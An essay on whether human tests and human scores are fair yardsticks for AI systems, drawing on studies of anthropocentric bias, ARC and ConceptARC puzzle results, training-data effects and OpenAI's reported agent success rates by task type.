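A test can use a task that people do without being human-centred. If a company wants an agent to repair its software, faults in that software are part of the environment where the agent will work, regardless of who used to repair them.

A human score can also be informative without being the standard for every agent. On many tasks the best recorded performance is still a person's, and it sets the top of the scale for fit. In chess, programs have held the record for decades, so a test that measured only whether a program could beat the human world champion would give all the leading programs the same mark.

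Requiring an artificial agent to use human mechanisms conflicts with the ecological account, because fit depends on what an agent achieves, not how it achieves it. The method still matters indirectly, since it affects how the agent performs when the environment changes, and directly if people have to follow the agent's reasoning.

The ecological account conflicts most with the common practice in AI of defining intelligence by human abilities. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) note that "artificial general intelligence" typically refers to a system that performs at or beyond human levels across a wide range of tasks. They object that "human-level" assumes a single dimension on which machines and people can be compared. Their own subject is awareness, by which they mean the ability to take in, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They would profile each system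 on several dimensions and consider its "ecological niche", much as a biologist would expect different things of a sociable crow and a solitary octopus.

### Why a human test may mislead

The argument against human tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test tracks an ability in people because of how people solve it.
2. A machine may pass or fail by another route.
3. So neither a pass nor a failure means the same for a machine as for a person.

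The first premise is easiest to see in a professional exam. Human memory is too limited for a law student to memorise every question examiners have ever set, so one who answers 200 unfamiliar questions correctly probably understands a good deal of law. Even in people, the link between score and understanding is imperfect, as the student who answered "c" to every question showed.

The second premise needs evidence for each test, because a machine that could have passed a test another way may not have done so. There is good evidence for some tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, which measured whether models could fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

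How much the conclusion matters depends on how often a machine takes another route. Suppose that half of those who take a test have the ability it is meant to measure. With these invented pass rates, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a test-taker has the ability:

| | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Has the ability, given a pass | Has the ability, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
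| People | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Machines | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |

A test that gives strong evidence about a person gives only weak evidence about a machine, but critics go too far when they say that human tests reveal nothing about machines. They are also wrong about tests that consist of the job itself. A company that wants bugs fixed can give a model new bugs and count how many it fixes, without inferring any underlying ability. It is risky to conclude from those fixes that the model can reason or do a programmer's other work.

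### Anthropocentric bias

Critics of AI often warn against crediting a machine with abilities it lacks. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two kinds of the opposite bias. One is denying a machine an ability because it fails for an unrelated reason, and the other is denying it because the machine's form of the ability differs from the human one.

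One kind of mistake, called auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused it. Researchers can test a language model's grasp of grammar by asking it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They can also compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better when researchers compared probabilities. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail it while still tracking whether a verb agrees with its subject.

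A model can also fail because it has done too little computation. One experimental model refines its internal state in repeated steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few steps the model favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. In other experiments, networks learning a form of addition had already developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until later in training.

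Unequal test conditions can produce the same mistake. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The psychologist Chaz Firestone had argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", like those between animals. Adding examples improved the models' performance, roughly as switching from objects to smells improved that of rats.

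Researchers sometimes disagree about which demands of a test are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. In a letter-string puzzle, the solver sees *abc* change to *abd* and has to make the analogous change to *pqrs*. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested people and GPT models on puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

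The results cannot settle whether the models lacked analogical reasoning, because that depends on whether counting positions is part of such reasoning. But anyone who wants to use such a model can test how well it does with the tools it will have at work. The test settings can greatly affect the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, a recent reasoning benchmark, when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

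If an auxiliary factor will be present where an agent is used, it should still count against the agent in that setting, even if the agent is competent in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, which concerns ideal conditions.

The other kind of bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a machine's method must lack generality if it differs from the human one. A model that had memorised a large table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but one that had learned a general method would be competent even if no person adds that way. They therefore judge competence by how general and flexible the method is.

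They consider the objection that human thought is the only suitable yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people have written. They accept that researchers have to begin with human abilities in order to have some idea of what to look for. But researchers may revise the list of abilities in light of what they find, and they should not require a model to resemble people before crediting it with an ability. This answer fits the ecological account well. Studies of bats also began with human hearing, and would have missed echolocation if they had stopped there.

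### An inflated picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that people often judge animals against a flattering picture of humans, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. It combines a human-centred definition of some ability with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. For example, someone might require an animal to understand the odds before crediting it with good judgement about chance, even though most people get the Monty Hall problem wrong.

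The same mistake can occur with machines. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a hidden set. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. A program could therefore have beaten the average person and still missed the prize. A high threshold is reasonable for a competition, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of what an ordinary person can do.

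The human score also depends on which attempts researchers count. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 puzzles of the same kind, each built around a basic concept such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports an accuracy of 91% for people, 52% for the winner of an earlier ARC competition and 25% for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues counted only people's first attempts and found an accuracy of 73%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 77% on its first attempts, which is above the 73% human score but below the 91% one.

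### Right answers from the wrong rules

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell draws six principles for testing machines from research on babies and animals:

- Be aware of the tendency to see human traits in other agents. A monkey that appears to smile is terrified.
- Doubt every explanation, including one's own, and run controls for the alternatives.
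- Vary the test items to see whether success survives.
- Ask what mechanism produced the result.
- Separate competence from performance.
- Study the errors, and publish results that go against the hypothesis.

Mitchell's main example of a missing control is Clever Hans, but a study of babies better shows how long it can take to check a result. In 2007 researchers reported that infants who watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred a second puppet that helped it over a third that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when it had been helped, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The first group disputed this in 2015. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is too rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss replications as lacking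 novelty.

Mitchell's own group applied the principles to ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues had o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answer each puzzle and state its rule. The models usually received each grid as an array of digits, with one digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

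In Mitchell's summary, models stated the intended rule in about 70% of their correct answers, and people did so in about 90% of theirs. According to the paper's more exact figures, when the models could run code, about 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules given with another 19% or so of people's correct answers. About 74% came with the intended rule, or 91% of those with a classifiable rule. If all the unclear rules had been unintended, people's share of unintended rules would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, because people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often, whereas the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values. But the researchers recorded no rules from people who answered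 incorrectly, and people saw coloured pictures rather than digits. Nobody has tested whether people given arrays of digits would find similar shortcuts.

When the models received pictures, the opposite problem appeared:

| Working from pictures, with code allowed | Correct answer | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

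All three models often identified the rule but failed to apply it, partly because they got the size of the grid wrong. Accuracy therefore overstated how well they captured the intended concepts when the input was digits and understated it when the input was pictures.

Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules incorrect, since they fit the examples. For a model that receives digits, the size of a digit is a real cue, and nothing in the puzzle marks it as irrelevant. On the ecological account, using that cue is a fault only if the model will be given grids where it no longer helps. In a preliminary experiment, the same group removed the cue by replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, probably because the model had adapted to the usual digits in training, although unfamiliar symbols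 may also be harder for it to read.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. They tested only models with public weights, which excludes the strongest ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so in about 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids and failed others.

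That is a serious weakness, but requiring all ten answers to be correct is also a severe test. A person who understood every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would solve all ten grids in only 60% of the puzzles. It would be better to give people the same puzzles and compare which grids each solver got wrong.

Mondorf and colleagues also checked how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together in a model's internal representation than two with different labels, where chance is 50%. In one of Qwen's middle layers, the figure was 73% when puzzles were labelled by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% when they were labelled by the human concept they were built around. The model therefore grouped puzzles in an orderly way, but its grouping differed from the one the benchmark's designers had in mind. A mechanistic chauvinist would count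 this against the model, but whether it should count depends on how well the grouping helps with new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues have not yet shown that the model uses the grouping to solve them.

### The training task as an environment

If a human test is a poor guide to a language model, researchers need another way to explain the model's successes and failures. They can take an ecological approach and examine the task its developers trained it on, as biologists examine the environment where an animal's ancestors evolved. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. A strategy that fits this environment should favour common text, even when a later task requires something rare.

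R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction in 2023 in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means predicting a sequence one piece at a time). GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. Both kinds of sentence are equally hard to decode for anyone who works letter by letter. GPT-4 would have received a middling score for decoding on a human exam, but its training task explains which messages it got wrong. Mitchell compares these traces of training to biases that modern people may retain from early evolution.

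Since GPT-4, developers have added a second kind of training, which rewards reasoning models for reaching correct answers, mainly in subjects such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check them. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the answer was probable. GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols suggests that reasoning models can also come to depend on the format used in their training.

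Mondorf and colleagues showed more directly how much the training environment matters. They trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each of their puzzles, and it solved 18% of the test grids. With 24 examples of each, the same kind of network solved 77%, more than any of the large models they had tested. The small network had about 18 million adjustable parameters, while Qwen3.5-27B has 27 billion. The comparison is uneven, since the large models saw only three examples of each puzzle, but it shows that a low score can reflect a shortage of relevant experience.

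Explaining a model's failures by its training data carries the same risk as explaining a monkey's gambling by its diet. Developers publish little about this data, so a critic can attribute almost any failure to something the data must have lacked. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating which answers were common before they looked at the errors. A model's training environment, like an animal's ancestral environment, can explain a strategy without showing how well it will work in use.

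### The case for human benchmarks

Chollet built human assumptions into ARC to compare learners fairly, which is a better reason than a belief that people set the standard for all minds. An agent that already knows a lot about a task may learn it quickly without being a good learner, so a tester has to control what agents know beforehand. Chollet therefore based the puzzles on ideas that people seem to acquire very early, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes, and tried to avoid anything that depends on schooling. Controlling prior knowledge in this way serves the same purpose as giving pigeons and students equal practice before comparing them.

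The control works only if the machine has the same starting knowledge as people. A model that receives the puzzles as digits has no picture in which to see an object, and it may have practised on thousands of published puzzles. Chollet acknowledged that ARC measures a "humanlike form" of intelligence, so anyone who treats a high score as a measure of intelligence in general is misreading the test. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to an ecological test because the solver has to discover the rules of small, unfamiliar games by playing them. This shows how the solver adapts as well as what it can already do.

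*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is more openly human-centred and defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities, taken from a leading theory of human test scores, and weights them equally. The definition is explicit and shows where a system is weak. The paper reports, for example, that the models of the time were very poor at storing long-term memories. But psychologists identified the ten abilities by observing which scores rise and fall together in people. Scores might group differently in machines, and then these would be the wrong abilities to measure. The equal weights are also a choice, as weights are on any single scale for AI systems.

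The best defence of human benchmarks is the ecological argument that people's work is the environment where these systems operate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for OpenAI, studied the use of Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

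Human tasks are the right tests for agents that do people's work, and human performance is a sensible comparison because the user would often otherwise do the work or hire someone. Whether an agent relies on human mechanisms can matter too. Beger and colleagues argue that to explain its reasoning to people, a system must grasp the abstractions they use, and such explanations would help anyone who has to check an agent's work. These reasons support testing agents on the work people actually do. They give much less support to using exams, which employers rely on because they predict how human candidates will work.

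### A profile by task

OpenAI has measured its agents on the work of its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", sets out to show where the agents' performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

| Task | Period | Success |
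|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to October | 25% |

The table describes tasks by the kind of work and by the hours a person would need, which is a human benchmark. Human hours predict success to some extent, since agents finished fewer of the longer tasks. But in October, completion rates differed by only 11 percentage points between the two lengths, compared with 54 between the two kinds of work. The kinds of work are probably near the extremes, which exaggerates the contrast, and they may also differ in length. Even so, someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular job would learn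 more from the kind of work than from how long a person would need.

The training environment explains this profile only in part. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, a likely weakness in systems rewarded mainly for answers a computer can check. But a computer can also check whether code for serving a model runs and how fast it is, and the agents did badly on this work. It may depend on details of OpenAI's own systems that the agents had rarely encountered, but this is a guess without evidence about their training.

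The figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving jobs, their overall success rate would rise from 47% to 57% when monitoring went from 40% to 60% of the work, with serving making up the rest. The agents would not have improved at either job. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October. To separate better agents from better delegation, the company would have to give the March and October agents the same set of tasks.
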